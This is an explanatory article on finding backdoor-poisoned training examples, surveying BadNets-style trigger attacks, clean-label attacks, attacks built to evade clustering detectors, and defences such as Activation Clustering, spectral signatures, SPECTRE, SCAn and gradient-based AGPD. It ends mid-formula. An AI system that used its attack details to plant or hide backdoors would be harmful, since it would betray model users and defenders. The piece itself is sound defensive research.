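# Detecting backdoor poisoning in training data by stress-testing models and analysing neuron activations

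## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine learning model learns from tampered training data. When a certain pattern appears in the input, the model gives an output that an attacker has chosen; otherwise it works as it should. Most organisations get at least some of their training examples from others. They download public datasets, pay crowdworkers for labels or collect what customers write and click, so anyone who supplies or handles the data can slip in altered examples. One family of defences looks for those examples by training a model on the suspect data and studying how it responds to each example, either by recording its neurons' activity or by disturbing the input or the network and measuring what changes. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, and work on language models is newer.

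### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They used a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, which a network had to sort into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They took images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the network on these images along with the unaltered ones. The yellow square is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. Speed limit is the target class, the label the attacker wants inputs containing the trigger to receive. The altered images are the poisoned examples, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate.

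Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network to bring its predictions closer to the given labels. The red octagon is enough for the network to label an ordinary stop sign correctly. The poisoned images show the same octagon but are labelled "speed limit", and only the yellow square distinguishes them from ordinary stop signs. The easiest way to reduce the error is therefore to associate the square with "speed limit". A small number of such images can have a large effect because, as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) explains, the usual training method gives more weight to examples that the model currently gets wrong.

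The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The network's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network they trained without poisoned data.

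A test on clean data misses the backdoor because no test image contains the trigger. The defender cannot add the trigger to the test set, since it may have any shape, size and position (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *STRIP*) and only the attacker knows which. Older forms of poisoning are easier to catch because they reduce the model's overall performance, and *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) notes that a user can expose them by checking accuracy on a local test set. The stop-sign attack did lower accuracy on clean images of speed limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a user without a cleanly trained version of the network has nothing to compare the 82.9% with.

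Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who also runs the training, which is more power than the attack needs. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues planted the same stop-sign backdoor by changing only some of the training images and their labels (*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, 2018). In face recognition, Chen, Liu and colleagues added about 50 poisoned examples to a training set of around 600,000 and reached an attack success rate above 90% without knowing anything about the model (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, 2017).

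Attack success rates are not always comparable. Turner and colleagues count only test images from outside the target class, because a genuine speed limit sign with a yellow square on it will get the label "speed limit" whether or not the network has a backdoor. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has no such restriction, so with ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate network without a backdoor would score 10%.

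### Dirty-label and clean-label attacks

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of the altered examples. This makes it easier to detect, because a person who looks at the images can see that the labels are wrong. Turner and colleagues tried a crude check for such mislabelling. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the 300 worst fits were poisoned.

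A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. In the traffic example, the attacker would put the yellow square on speed limit signs in the training data, then on a stop sign in the street. This simple version hardly works, because the network can already recognise a speed limit sign from its ordinary features and learns to rely little on the square. When Turner and colleagues restricted the standard attack to correctly labelled images, its success rate exceeded 50% for only one class, even at 25% poisoning. They then distorted the images slightly before adding the trigger, so that a person still sees the right object but the ordinary features are harder for the network to classify and it relies on the trigger instead.

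*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still reach a lower attack success rate. One exception is the attack in *Narcissus* (2022), which made a model assign triggered images from arbitrary classes to the target class after poisoning 0.05% of the training set. This is 0.5% of the target class, so readers comparing poisoning rates between papers should check whether each percentage refers to the whole training set or only the target class.

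### How to score a detector

The crude check above is a detector, so its results can illustrate the usual measures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags (20 out of 100, or 20%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples that it flags (280 out of 49,900, or about 0.6%). Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned (20 out of 300, or about 7%). Precision is low despite the low FPR because clean images outnumbered poisoned ones by about 500 to 1. Precision depends directly on the poisoning rate, while TPR and FPR do not.

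All three change with the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an example. If Turner and colleagues had inspected 3,000 images instead of 300, they would have found at least as much poison but looked at more clean images. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It measures how well the scores separate the two groups but doesn't show where to put the threshold, which is often the harder part in practice.

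Some papers use other names for these rates. Gao and colleagues call the FPR the false rejection rate. Their false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that the detector misses, which equals one minus the TPR.

### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network is a long calculation that runs in layers. An image enters as a list of pixel values. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation. A simple nonlinear function then turns the pre-activation into the activation, which is the number that the neuron outputs. For a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

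pre-activation: z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

activation: a = φ(z)

Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives one probability for each class. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Training sets the weights w and the biases b, while the function φ stays fixed.

A common choice of φ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Pre-activations of −0.1 and −5 both become 0, so the difference between them is lost. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues therefore study the values before the function is applied. Image networks usually apply the same neuron at many positions in the picture, which gives a grid of values, and Zheng and colleagues keep the largest.

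Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. In one of their poisoned traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues compared the average activations in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the picture) for clean and triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the others. A backdoor neuron is one whose response to triggered inputs contributes strongly to the output the attacker wants. Zheng and colleagues measure this contribution by removing a neuron and recording how far the network's error on triggered images falls.

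### Three questions about a backdoor

Authors often use "backdoor detection" for three tasks: deciding whether a model is backdoored, finding poisoned training examples, and checking whether a new input carries a trigger. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a Python toolbox of attacks and defences, puts filtering training data and screening new inputs under one heading, "sample diagnosis". But these tasks can give different results. The weak clean-label attack that Turner and colleagues tried first leaves many poisoned examples in the training set but barely any backdoor in the model. An attacker who controls the training can also set the weights by hand, creating a backdoor without any poisoned examples.

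Model-level detection determines only whether a model contains a backdoor. It doesn't require the training data, so it suits someone who has downloaded a trained model and must decide whether to use it. This defender needs the model's weights or, for some methods, only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. They usually also need a clean reference set, a small collection of trusted examples that shows what normal responses look like. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods start from a trained model. They call access to clean examples a standard assumption in the literature.

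Example-level detection identifies which training examples are poisoned. The defender needs the training data and a network trained on it, plus access to the network's internals if the method reads activations. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, in which the defender controls the training completely and has a small, clean reference set without labels, but does not know whether any examples are poisoned, how many there are, what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. The method of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues needs no trusted data, which is an advantage when nobody can vouch for any part of the dataset.

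A defender screens new inputs while the model is in use. STRIP, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs only the model's outputs and some held-out clean images, not the training data. But a defender can also run the same test on every image in the training set, so Li and colleagues count STRIP among the existing ways to find poisoned training examples. Good results on new inputs do not guarantee good results on training images, because the network has already trained on those images and may respond to them differently.

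### The common procedure

Example-level methods differ in what they measure, but most of them follow the same steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, with any poison still in it.
2. Run every training example through that network.
3. Record the activations, or apply a stress test.
4. Turn the result into a suspicion score for each example, or for each group of examples.
5. Set a threshold.
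6. Inspect the examples above it, and remove them or correct their labels.
7. Train again on what remains.

The defender uses the network from step 1 to check the training data for poisoning, and does not deploy it. The network should contain the backdoor, because a network that has not learned the trigger may respond to a poisoned stop sign as it would to any other mislabelled image.

A stress test perturbs the input or the network and measures how the model's response changes. The more common terms in papers are perturbation, probing a model and stimulating a neuron.

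A clean reference set helps most in step 5. The defender scores these trusted examples and sets the threshold so that, say, only 1% of them exceed it. This fixes the false positive rate in advance, as long as the trusted examples resemble the clean part of the training set. Gao and colleagues set their threshold this way. A defender without trusted examples has to judge from the scores alone, or assume an upper limit on how much of a class an attacker could have poisoned.

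Images can be quick to inspect. In the traffic example, a flagged group of images labelled "speed limit" contains stop signs with Post-it notes on them.

### Unusual activations, unusually stable predictions

Poisoned examples may look abnormal inside the network. A backdoored network classifies both a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit", but it uses the features of a speed limit sign for the first and those of a stop sign plus the square for the second. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues used this difference to build Activation Clustering, which groups training examples by their activations.

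Under a stress test, the same poisoned examples may stand out because the model's predictions for them barely change. Gao and colleagues blended a handwritten 8 with other digits, and the predictions varied with the digit they mixed in. When the 8 carried the trigger, the model always predicted 7, the attacker's target, because the trigger was still strong enough after blending to determine the prediction. Low variation therefore suggests poisoning, and a defender who looked for erratic predictions would flag the clean images instead.

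A model's predictions tend to be more stable on poisoned images than on clean ones, but this depends on the trigger and on how stability is measured. Li and colleagues switched off random neurons and measured how much the network's confidence varied. When the trigger was a BadNets-style patch, confidence clearly varied less on poisoned images. With WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, it sometimes varied as much as on clean images or more.

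## Grouping training examples by their activations

The earliest methods for finding poisoned examples through a trained network date from 2018. They use the network's activations to look for a second group of examples within each class. In the stop-sign attack, the second group in the class "speed limit" would be the stop signs with a yellow square.

A layer with 100 neurons turns each training example into 100 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 100-dimensional space. Examples that activate the same neurons to similar degrees lie close together. If the poisoned examples in a class lie in one region and the genuine ones in another, a standard statistical procedure can separate them without any information about the trigger.

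### Activation Clustering

For every training example, Chen and colleagues record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the class probabilities. The simpler features in earlier layers carry little information about poisoning and may only add noise. On handwritten digits, detection improved when they used the last hidden layer alone.

They then split the examples by label and treat each class separately. (Their pseudocode splits by the class that the network predicts. For a poisoned example that the network has learned, this is the same class.)

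Before grouping the examples, the method compresses each list of activations to 10 numbers. Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, because a point's near and far neighbours end up at similar distances from it. The method uses independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of each other. This worked better than the more common principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance. Compressing to 6 or 14 numbers gave similar results.

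The grouping uses 2-means clustering. The algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Chen and colleagues also tried three more elaborate clustering methods and found 2-means the best for speed and accuracy.

However, 2-means always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poison in it, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

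### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

Chen and colleagues propose three checks. The most expensive is to remove a suspicious cluster, train a new network on the remaining data and let it classify the removed examples. They call this exclusionary reclassification. The new network has not learned that a stop sign with a yellow square is a speed limit, so it should recognise the poisoned images as stop signs. If the removed images were genuine speed limit signs, it should mostly give them their own label back. The score is a ratio:

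ratio = l / p

Here l is the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to their given label, and p is the number that it assigns to the most common other class. A ratio l/p below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned. The check also identifies the source class, so the defender knows how to correct the labels. It relies on the clustering to have caught nearly all the poisoned examples. If enough of them stayed in the training data to plant the backdoor again, the new network would still classify the removed stop signs as speed limits, and the ratio would wrongly mark them as clean.

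Another check, which needs no extra training, compares the sizes of the two clusters. In the experiments, 2-means put over 99% of the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the genuine ones, so the smaller cluster's share of the class was close to the share that was poisoned. Clean classes tended to split more evenly. A defender who assumes that an attacker can poison at most 20% of a class can therefore suspect any cluster that holds less than 20% of its class. However, if an attacker supplies half of the class, it splits evenly and looks clean.

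The last check asks how well two clusters fit the data at all. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the class is the average over its examples. It is close to 1 for two tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 when the algorithm has cut a single cloud in half. A high score suggests poison, and the defender then suspects the smaller cluster. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no clean data to measure it on.

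### Why poisoned and genuine members separate

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a backdoored network must still tell ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed limit signs, or its accuracy on clean data would fall. Its last hidden layer therefore keeps the two classes apart. A stop sign with a yellow square looks almost exactly like other stop signs, so its activations should lie near theirs and away from those of genuine speed limit signs. Training does not reward the network for separating one speed limit sign from another.

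One test used a network for handwritten digits in which 7, 8 and 9 shared one label, and the training data for that label was poisoned with images of 4, 5 and 6. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned images grouped together, close to the ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s, which the network was not trained to tell apart, overlapped much more.

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) place more emphasis on the trigger itself. They poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with 200 images (0.5% of the training set), all from one source class. The resulting network still assigned 54.6% of triggered images from all classes to the target class. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target. It had evidently learned to associate the trigger with the target label largely independently of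 the rest of the image.

Both accounts predict a gap between poisoned and genuine members of the target class, but they differ on how an attacker might close it. If the trigger dominates the activations of poisoned images, an attack that forces the network to use the trigger and the sign together should narrow the gap. Tang and colleagues built such an attack, which led them to the detector described below.

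### Digits, traffic signs and film reviews

Chen and colleagues ran their main test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and each poisoned digit was labelled as the next digit up, so a 3 was labelled 4 and a 9 was labelled 0. With 10% poisoning, Activation Clustering correctly classified 99.97% of the examples as poisoned or clean. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, was 99.96%.

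Applying the same clustering to the raw pixels instead of the activations lowered accuracy to 58.6% and F1 to 15.8%. This was less accurate than flagging nothing, which would have been right about 90% of the time. At 33% poisoning, accuracy on the raw pixels rose to 90.8%, but the activations still gave a near-perfect split. The separation therefore comes mostly from what the network learned in training. The trigger covers only a few pixels of the image but makes a large difference in the last hidden layer.

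The traffic-sign test repeated the stop-sign attack on small images sorted into five classes. Activation Clustering found all the poisoned images without a false alarm at both 15% and 33% poisoning. Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so they could not test the method at those rates. The method also worked on classes that mix different kinds of image. The warning-sign class includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, and when its poisoned images came from both stop signs and speed limits, the clusters still separated poisoned from clean with 100% accuracy.

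The third dataset was film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, which a network classified as positive or negative. The attack took positive reviews, added the signature "-travelerthehorse" at the end and labelled them negative. Clustering the reviews labelled negative gave one group of 4,798 and another of 479.

Each check from the previous section applies to this split. The smaller cluster holds 9% of the class, well below half. The silhouette score is 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the same class without poison. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller cluster and trained again, the new network classified 95% of the removed reviews as positive.

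A defender would still want to see what the clusters contain. Reviews can't be averaged into one picture as images can, so Chen and colleagues used a topic model, an algorithm that lists words which tend to occur together. For the larger cluster, it listed words such as "bad", "dull" and "never". For the smaller one, the first word of both topics was the trigger, followed by "good", "fun" and "funni" (the program cuts off word endings). Praise is unusual in a set of negative reviews, yet one review in this cluster called its film the best indie of the year. A made-up word at the top of both lists is even more unusual. The cluster's size also matches the attack's 10% poisoning rate, since its 479 reviews are 10% of 4,798.

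A defender who corrects the labels can continue training the existing network instead of starting from scratch. On MNIST, this took 14 passes through the corrected examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. Error rates for the reported digits fell from 31–35% to 1.6% or less.

### Warning signs in the same results

The clustering was nearly perfect in these tests, but two of the three checks gave less clear results. Chen and colleagues tried all three checks on 10 classes, each with and without poison, and the table shows the results for 7 of them.

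| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Ratio l/p, poisoned | Ratio l/p, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.47 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 combined | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 23.74 |
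| Speed limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.83 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 315.5 |

Clean classes sometimes split unevenly. The clean 4s and the combined class of 7s, 8s and 9s both split 30/70, while the warning signs, with 30% poison, split 29/71. No rule based on size alone can separate these cases. Size is useful here only if the defender can rule out poisoning on that scale in advance.

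Silhouette scores also overlap, with poisoned classes scoring as low as 0.09 and clean ones as high as 0.11. A threshold of 0.12 would have missed the poisoned 2s and the poisoned warning signs. Chen and colleagues write that each poisoned class scored consistently higher than its clean version, but they report the same score for poisoned and clean warning signs.

Retraining separated poisoned from clean clusters across all ten classes. The poisoned clusters had ratios of at most 0.13 and the clean ones at least 3.54, on either side of the threshold of 1. A few printed ratios do not match the printed percentages (for the reviews, 5% divided by 95% is about 0.05, not 0.01), but the differences are too small to move any cluster across the threshold. The ratio also works when the new network has become worse at recognising the removed examples. After one cluster of clean 5s was removed, the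 new network labelled only 57% of them as 5, but it scattered the rest over several other digits, so the ratio was still 9.4. Chen and colleagues concluded that retraining was the best automatic check.

These results date from 2018 and come from attacks with a visible patch or an unusual word as the trigger, wrong labels, and poison making up roughly a tenth of the target class or more. In *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Activation Clustering on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. It found none of the poisoned images in a BadNets attack on a single target class. The attack poisoned 5,000 images, or 10% of the training set, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so about half of the target class was poison. In another BadNets attack, with the same trigger aimed at five target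 classes, Activation Clustering found 97.46% of the poison. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the high poisoning rate caused the failure in the single-target attack, and the contrast between the two results supports this explanation.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposes a method that scores each example individually, whereas Activation Clustering divides a class into two groups and then has to judge the division. The method finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most and measures how far each example lies along it.

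For a class with n training examples, let R(xᵢ) be the list of activations for example xᵢ. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the average R̄ of all the activations in the class.
2. Subtract it from each example's activations and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of M. This is the direction of length 1 along which the rows of M vary most.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

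The dot product measures how far the example lies from the class average along the direction v, and squaring makes the sign irrelevant. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores from each class and trains a new network on the rest. If the defender believes a class holds at most ε poisoned examples, they remove 1.5ε to leave a margin for error.

Why should v point towards the poison? Suppose now that ε is the share of the class that is poisoned, and that Δ is the difference between the average activations of clean and poisoned examples. The covariance matrix of the class, which records the variance in every direction, is then

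Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the ordinary spread within each group. The last comes from the gap between the groups and adds variance only along Δ. If the gap is large enough, this term outweighs the others and v lines up with Δ. The overall average also lies much nearer to the clean examples, because there are more of them. With 10% poison, the distance from the overall average is 0.1 of the gap for the average clean example and 0.9 for the average poisoned one. The squares of these distances differ by a factor of 81, before accounting for the ordinary spread within each group.

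Tran and colleagues prove that the method works when the squared distance between the two averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 10% poison, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and with 1% about 24.5σ. They did not optimise the constants, so the method may succeed with smaller gaps. But the dependence on ε matters in practice, because an attack that needs fewer poisoned examples is harder to detect this way.

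Their experiments on CIFAR-10 took images from one class, added a coloured pixel, an X or an L shape, and put 250 or 500 of them into another class that already had 5,000 images. When they added planes labelled as birds, the largest singular value of the bird class rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207, so the poison had added variance mainly in one direction. As with the digits, the method failed on raw pixels. Simpler measurements of the activations, such as the length of each example's activation vector or its position along a random direction, did not separate the groups well enough.

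In 9 of the 16 main runs, the removal step removed every poisoned image. The worst run left 57 of 250. The backdoor in that run was weak, with an attack success rate of only 74.2% before removal, whereas the nine runs with no poison left all started at 92% or more. The method finds poisoned images by the trace the backdoor leaves in the activations, and this trace is weaker in a network that has only partly learned the backdoor. The 57 remaining images were too few to plant the backdoor when the network was retrained on data that still included them. The attack then succeeded on 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

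Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets", to see whether a more varied class would hide the poison. With cars labelled as pets, the method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. With pets labelled as cars, at most six remained.

Spectral signatures rank examples but do not determine whether a class is poisoned, so the algorithm removes examples from every class. With 250 poisoned images in one class of CIFAR-10, it would remove 375 images from each of the ten classes, 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of all clean images. This was acceptable for an automatic filter, because the retrained networks' accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92% to 93%, the same as without poison. But a person checking the flagged images by hand would find at least 14 clean ones for every poisoned one. The defender also has to guess ε.

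*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) independently tested spectral signatures on poisoned images whose activations differed little from those of genuine members of the target class. The method found none of the poisoned images in most of the class pairs, even though the detector was given the right class. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) later applied the method to models of program code, where the attacks reached a 100% success rate at poisoning rates as low as 1%.

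### Whitening the activations first

The direction of greatest variance need not be the direction of the poison. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, address this by rescaling the activations before they look for outliers. They first estimate the average μ and the covariance Σ of the clean examples and then transform each example's activations:

R′(x) = Σ^(−1/2) (R(x) − μ)

Whitening rescales the activation space so that clean examples vary by the same amount in every direction. Anything that still stands out is unlikely to be ordinary variation.

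Suppose, for example, that the activations of a class's clean images have a variance of 100 in one direction, perhaps because the lighting differs, and a variance of 1 in another. Poisoned images make up 5% of the class, and their activations have the same spread but are centred 10 units away in the second direction. This gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance in that direction, raising it to 5.75. Lighting still has by far the larger variance, so spectral signatures would flag unusually bright or dark photographs. Whitening divides the first variance by 100 and the second by 1, which leaves variances of 1 and 5.75. The direction with the most variance is then the one that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones.

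The defender doesn't know which examples are clean. If the defender computed Σ from the whole class, poison included, whitening would set the variance to 1 in every direction and erase the signal it should bring out. Hayase and colleagues therefore use robust statistics, which are estimators that a minority of extreme points cannot shift very far, to approximate the statistics of the clean data from the contaminated class.

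Whitening cannot help where poisoned and clean examples overlap in every direction. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on an attack against distilled datasets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poison on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10. The test made detection easier by restricting the search to the target class, which a real defender would not know.

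### Testing for one group or two

To close the gap, Tang and colleagues built an attack that adds a second kind of altered image to the training data. In the traffic example, the attacker would still put the yellow square on stop signs and label them "speed limit", but would also put it on yield signs and label those correctly. The network then has to learn that the square matters only on a stop sign, so its activations for poisoned images depend on the sign as well as the square. This brings the activations of poisoned and genuine members of the target class closer together, and Tang and colleagues found that Activation Clustering could no longer reliably tell them apart.

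Their detector, SCAn (statistical contamination analyser), makes up for the smaller gap with information from the other classes. It treats the activations of an image as the sum of two parts:

R(x) = identity of the class + variation

In face recognition, the identity part represents features of the person, such as eye colour, and the variation part represents pose and expression. SCAn assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class, since everyone turns their head and smiles. It estimates the identities and the shared variation with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating the two parts for each image and updating the overall estimates until they stop changing.

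It then compares two explanations of each class. Under the first, all images share one identity and differ only by the usual variation. Under the second, the class mixes two groups with different identities, each with the usual variation around it. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the second explanation fits:

J = 2 log (likelihood with two groups / likelihood with one group)

Two groups always fit at least as well as one, because a two-group model has more freedom. A class is therefore suspicious only if its J is unusually large compared with the J values of the other classes.

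Activation Clustering doesn't estimate how examples ordinarily vary within a class. If half the speed limit signs were photographed at dusk, 2-means might well split the class by lighting. SCAn estimates ordinary variation from all the classes together, so if lighting also varied among stop signs and yield signs, it could treat the difference as normal. A smaller shift in a direction in which no other class varies would be stronger evidence of poisoning.

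This advantage depends on the assumption that classes vary in the same ways, which Tang and colleagues consider reasonable for faces and traffic signs. The assumption is less plausible for a dataset with classes as different as ships and cats. SCAn also needs a clean reference set, and Tang and colleagues tested sizes from 10% of the training set down to 1% to find how small it could be. Because the test looks for unusual classes, it has few clean classes for comparison when many are poisoned at once. SCAn detected no poison in Yuan and colleagues' attacks with five target classes.

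### Directions of activation gradients

The methods so far rely on poisoned and genuine members of the target class having different activations. Yuan and colleagues instead observe that a backdoored network tends to move both groups towards the same region, because it has to give them the same label. The images start out very different, so the network must move them in different directions. Their method, AGPD (activation gradient based poisoned sample detection), compares these directions.

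A gradient shows how an output would change if one nudged the quantities it depends on. For each neuron in a layer, Yuan and colleagues calculate how much the score for the example's label would rise if the neuron's activation rose slightly. (The score, or logit, is the number that the network later converts into a probability.) They average this over all positions in the image:

g = average over positions of ∂(score for the label) / ∂(activation)

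The result is one number per neuron. An activation tells how strongly a neuron responds to the image, while the gradient tells how much the predicted label depends on that response. Yuan and colleagues ignore the length of the gradient and keep only its direction. They pick one trusted image from the class as a reference and measure the angle θ between its gradient and that of every other example:

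cos θ = (g · g₀) / (|g| |g₀|)

When these angles are plotted as points on a circle, those from a clean class cluster in a short arc, while those from the target class spread over a longer stretch. Within the target class, genuine images lie near the reference and poisoned images form a separate arc further around the circle.

To find the target class, the method measures this spread. It picks the example that lies furthest from the reference and computes every example's cosine twice, once with the reference (cos θ_ref) and once with the furthest example (cos θ_far). The dispersion of the class is

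ρ = √( average of (cos θ_ref − cos θ_far)² )

If all gradients point almost the same way, both cosines are close to 1 for every example and ρ is close to 0. If the class consists of two tight groups at right angles, each example has a cosine of 1 with one end and 0 with the other, and ρ is 1. The method counts a class as a target if its dispersion ρ exceeds the median of all classes by more than about 7.4 times a scaled version of the classes' typical distance from that median. It runs this test on every layer and keeps the layer where a class stands out most, usually a late intermediate one. When every class is a target, none stands out, so the method uses a fixed threshold of 0.3 for ρ instead.

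Within a suspect class, each example then gets a score for its closeness to the trusted reference:

s = (1 − cos θ_far) / ((1 − cos θ_far) + (1 − cos θ_ref))

An example whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the furthest gradient and 0.2 with the reference scores 0.01 / 0.81, or about 0.012. The method removes every example that scores below 0.05, finds the furthest remaining example and repeats until the class is empty. It then picks the round at which it should have stopped. This is where the distribution of scores barely changes from one round to the next, because the poisoned examples are gone and few clean ones have been removed.

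Yuan and colleagues tested AGPD at a poisoning rate of 10% for dirty-label attacks and 5% for clean-label attacks. Averaged over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, it had a TPR of 96.66% and an FPR of 0.17%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the averages over eight attacks were 99.92% and 0.14%. The lowest TPR on CIFAR-10 was 88.25%, for an attack that gives each image a different trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the TPR was still around 90% for most attacks. When the researchers trained new networks on the filtered CIFAR-10 data, the attack success rate was below 5% for eight of the nine attacks they list and 9.67% for the other.

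They also checked whether gradients separate the two groups better than activations. For eight attacks, they computed silhouette scores for the target class in both spaces and took the best layer in each. The gradients scored higher every time. The score rose from 0.529 to 0.664 for a BadNets patch and from 0.379 to 0.515 for the attack of Tang and colleagues. It rose only from 0.457 to 0.466 for the attack with a different trigger on each image, which is consistent with the weaker detection of that attack.

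The method needs only a few trusted examples. Most experiments used 10 per class, which is 100 images for CIFAR-10, and the true positive rate stayed above 90% for many attacks with just one image per class. The trusted images can come from a different dataset with the same classes. Using more of them mainly lowers the false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, the calculation took about five minutes on one graphics card after training, compared with one minute for Activation Clustering.

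The false positive rate is less stable than the averages suggest. With a different network design, VGG19-BN, it rose to 6.90% for BadNets and 8.17% for another attack on CIFAR-10. At 8.17%, the method removes almost 3,700 clean images along with 5,000 poisoned ones. The rate is also sensitive to the rule for choosing the final round, which averages over a window of 10 rounds. For a clean-label attack with a striped trigger, a window of 12 raised the false positive rate from 0.04% to 3.83%. That is about 1,800 clean images, in an attack that leaves only 2,500 clean images in the target class. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned cannot directly tell which window is right.

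## Examining and stimulating individual neurons

Clustering and the related methods above treat a layer's activations as one long list of numbers, but a trigger may change only a few of them. In an invented example, a layer has 512 neurons whose values vary independently with a variance of 1, and a trigger raises one neuron's value by 6. The average squared distance is 2 × 512 = 1,024 between two clean examples and 1,060 between a clean and a poisoned one, so plain distances barely reflect the trigger. But the values of the affected neuron fall into two groups that hardly overlap. The difficulty is finding that neuron among the thousands in a network.

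### Two groups of values in one neuron

Zheng and colleagues compared pre-activations for images with and without a trigger in a poisoned network. In an ordinary neuron, the values roughly follow a bell curve (a normal or Gaussian distribution), and the trigger hardly changes it. In a backdoor neuron, triggered images produce a second bell curve with a different average. Over the whole training set, the neuron's values are therefore a mixture:

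(1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ′, σ′²)

Here ρ is the poisoning rate, and N(μ, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In ordinary neurons the two parts nearly coincide, while in backdoor neurons μ and μ′ are separated. Zheng and colleagues call this an assumption based on observation and write that their methods work only where it holds.

A defender who has the poisoned training set can't plot the two curves separately, but can still measure how far the combined values depart from a single bell curve. The measure is the differential entropy:

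h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

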